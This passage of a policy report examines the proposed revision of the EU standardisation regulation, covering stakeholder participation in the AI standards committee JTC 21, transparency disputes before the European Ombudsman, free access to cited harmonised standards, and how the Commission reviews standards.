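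German organisations were wary well before October 2026. KAN had published a critical assessment of common specifications in October 2024 and a statement on Omnibus IV in August 2025, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. In *Regulation (EU) No. 1025/2012 on European Standardisation*, BDI, the federation of German industry, asks for a targeted revision of the existing system and wants harmonised standards to remain "the backbone of EU product legislation". *Securing Europe's Competitive Edge on the International Market* (2025), from the engineering association VDMA, also strongly supports a revision. EuroCommerce (2025), which represents retailers and wholesalers, suggested public funding for the work that precedes a standard and faster citation once the standard is finished. For AI, the funding would be more useful, because citation accounts for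 little of the delay.

Reactions since October have been friendlier to the proposal as a whole. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and open standards, calls it a step in the right direction (Adach 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, whose article closely follows OpenForum Europe's post, accepts common specifications as a last resort in strictly defined cases. So do the small-business groups, in much the same terms as they accept designated organisations. Both positions are compatible with Article 41, which makes the Commission wait for the standards organisations to fail, but are harder to reconcile with a power to act whenever the Commission considers a matter urgent.

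## Who writes European standards and who may read them

Even with common specifications as a fallback, committees such as JTC 21 would write most European standards. Critics object to who takes part in this work, how little outsiders can see of it, and having to pay to read the result. A reform can resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others, though they are often raised together. If the Commission put every cited standard online for free, the job-screening company could read the one on quality management but still could not find out who wrote it.

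### Who takes part

Article 5 of Regulation 1025/2012 requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, and environmental and social interests, but it sets no quotas. The EU funds four organisations to represent these interests, and all four follow the work on AI standards, according to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU grants per year, for all standards work |
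|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complains that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Commission has no official figures on this and pointed instead to a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched on 14 March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the committee's experts.

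This does not show that the committee is balanced. The majority combines four different groups, so industry could still be the largest single group. "Independents" may include consultants who work for technology companies. A headcount also gives a professor who attends twice a year the same weight as a company employee who works on standards full-time.

The charge of domination is not proven either. SBS leads the working group that produced EN 18286, the only AI standard cited so far. The experts also do not make the final decision, since the national standardisation bodies vote on the text, and they rejected the first version of EN 18286.

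Because the national bodies vote, their membership matters too. Consumer and other public-interest groups are poorly represented in many national committees, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, a summary that predates the Commission's proposal. ANEC's experts can argue their case in every JTC 21 working group, but if consumer groups are missing from the national committees, few people there will make the same points when it is time to vote.

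The Commission considers industry's large role reasonable because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards. This argument is good for test methods but weaker for questions about rights. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes keeping matters such as the definition of fundamental rights out of standards. ANEC likewise wants standards to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions.

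The make-up of the committees would matter less if lawmakers could separate the two kinds of question. This is difficult for AI because the Commission has asked for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights, and someone has to decide how representative the job-screening company's CVs must be.

The Commission says its proposal would widen participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Three groups that represent small firms, SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, said in an October statement published by EUbusiness that the proposal broadly keeps the current framework for including stakeholders. But they fear it would limit their role to standards the Commission has requested in support of EU law. In their joint paper of 3 December, the groups welcome the proposal's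 objectives and call for stronger representation of small firms, according to SBS.

The limit would change little for the requested AI standards, which support an EU law. It would matter more for ordinary European standards and for international ones, which small firms also use to win customers and enter markets. It could also bring small firms in too late, because CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards. If a representative can join only after the Commission has sent a request, ISO or IEC may already have made the main choices.

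Consumer groups have a similar concern about international work. ANEC wants clearer guidance on when European standardisation may be outsourced, and more support for underrepresented groups taking part in ISO and IEC. BEUC would let the Commission require in a request that drafting stay within the European system. The Commission acknowledges that the four EU-funded organisations still find it hard to contribute to international standards.

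### Participation and speed

Shorter deadlines could make participation harder. ANEC supports timely standards but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. JTC 21's emergency measures, for example, favoured small groups of experts already active in the committee. A large company can send someone to several such groups at once, while an organisation with one or two AI experts has to choose which to join.

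However, leaving people out can also delay a standard. Some of the objections that defeated the first version of EN 18286 might have come up earlier if more of the people who raised them had been in the working group.

Wider participation and shorter deadlines therefore seem compatible if the additional people join at the start and someone pays for their time. Extra rounds of comments at the end would slow the work down. The four organisations' grants total about €4.2 million a year, only 1.4% of the €300 million the reform would supposedly save annually. However, the savings would presumably go mostly to companies, while the EU budget pays for the grants.

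### What outsiders can see

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI must publish their work programmes and send drafts to the Commission on request. CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. JTC 21 has a website and a public newsletter, but according to a newsletter issue from ETUC, all ongoing projects are confidential and readers should ask their national standardisation bodies for details. Outsiders can read and comment on a draft during the public enquiry, after the experts have settled most of the text.

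Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission whether this allowed enough democratic control, given that JTC 21 publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. Under the same code, experts who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants without consent.

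In May 2025 the group asked for the experts' affiliations, along with the agendas and minutes of the working group drafting the quality management standard. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The agendas and minutes are on an internal platform that CEN-CENELEC manages. Five officials from the AI Office and a few of their colleagues can log in, but the only affiliation they can see there for an expert is the national body that appointed them.

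By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, under which the public could see the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. Consultants would also have to declare their interests and name the clients they represent. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She sent the Commission detailed questions and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

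The European Commission argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. In its view, the public interest that can justify releasing a cited standard therefore does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that it must refuse access to these documents because disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

The first step of this argument is sound, since an uncited standard gives no presumption of conformity. The second step goes further than the case law. In April 2026, Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court of Justice had not decided whether an overriding public interest could also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. There is a case for such an interest, because the public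 can no longer influence a standard's text once the Commission has cited it.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do this.

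Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced the decision in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory lost on its main charge, that the Commission had failed in its duties, although the headline could give the impression that the complaint succeeded. It did win support for more openness, but the Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

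The 2026 proposal would go further by requiring the European standardisation organisations, and any others the Commission designates, to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ. The public could then check claims about who dominates a committee without relying on a questionnaire.

Some may object that experts will speak less freely if outsiders know who they are. This is a stronger argument against publishing detailed minutes than against publishing a list of participants, which would not reveal who said what. But if a consultancy could be listed without naming the technology company that pays it, the list would omit one of the main things Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know.

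### Who can read the finished standard

National standardisation bodies sell standards. Under Article 6 of Regulation 1025/2012, they must encourage small firms' access to standards, for example with free summaries and special rates. But the full text usually costs money, even when following the standard is the easiest way to comply with an EU law.

The Court of Justice considered this in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, decided on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel, under the EU's rules on public access to documents. Those rules let the Commission refuse access to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

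The Court of Justice overturned that decision. It had already held in the James Elliott case that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. It now reasoned that the rule of law requires free access to EU law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, which by its own reasoning now include EN 18286. The job-screening company should therefore be able to get the text on request. It has no such right to the drafts on datasets and bias, which matter more to it.

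The judgment left some questions about finished standards open. It concerned requests for documents, and filing a request is less convenient than opening a web page. The Court also did not decide whether a harmonised standard can have copyright protection, so a company that obtains one from the Commission cannot assume that republishing it is allowed.

The 2026 proposal would make cited standards available free of charge, which would help others as well as manufacturers. For example, a rejected applicant who suspects that screening software treated them unfairly could read which bias tests the provider was supposed to run, instead of having only the Act's general wording.

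The main objection is the cost of free access. CEN and CENELEC hold the rights to use their experts' contributions commercially, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. Free access would reduce the income from these sales, leaving the bodies with less to spend unless someone replaced it. In their statement to EUbusiness, the small-business groups do not reject free access, but they warn that it must not reduce support for small firms' experts in technical committees. Their concern is reasonable, because paying for free access out of the grants for participation would give small firms less influence on what the standards require.

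ANEC is more cautious and proposes controlled read-only access for all potential users, in several languages. Read-only access usually means people can read a standard on screen but not download or copy it. Companies that work with a standard every day might still buy it, so the national bodies would keep some of their sales. ANEC also asks for machine-readable formats. The European Builders Confederation also likes this idea, because construction alone has around 600 harmonised standards.

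International standards are harder to make free to read because ISO and IEC have their own copyright and sales to protect when CEN or CENELEC adopts their texts. If citation in the EU made a text free to read, ISO and IEC might be less willing to let Europe use it. Adach lists access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU law, among the problems behind the revision. The AI standards depend less on ISO and IEC because JTC 21 wrote several of the main ones itself.

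### Who checks the standards

Wider participation would not guarantee that a standard complies with the law, so the Commission still has to check each one. ANEC wants a permanent, multidisciplinary body within the Commission to replace the HAS consultants. It also thinks the Commission should keep final responsibility for ensuring that harmonised standards comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

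For AI, the Commission has already moved in this direction by using its own staff. In a trial review of the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. But the staff used the checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for HAS consultants. Some of its criteria suit AI well, such as clear wording and reproducible tests. Another is that requirements should concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company, which is an odd test for a quality management standard such as EN 18286. A permanent body could develop criteria for such cases and carry its experience from one standard to the next.

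According to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, the proposal's Centre of Excellence would organise the Commission's own standardisation work and coordinate its relations with the standards organisations. This is not quite what ANEC asked for. The idea for the centre goes back to the Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy, which also introduced the role of Chief Standardisation Officer.

Parliament and the Council could have the centre assess standards. It would then need lawyers and specialists in fundamental rights as well as engineers. It should probably be separate from any team that drafts common specifications, since officials who have written their own text might judge a competing standard too harshly.
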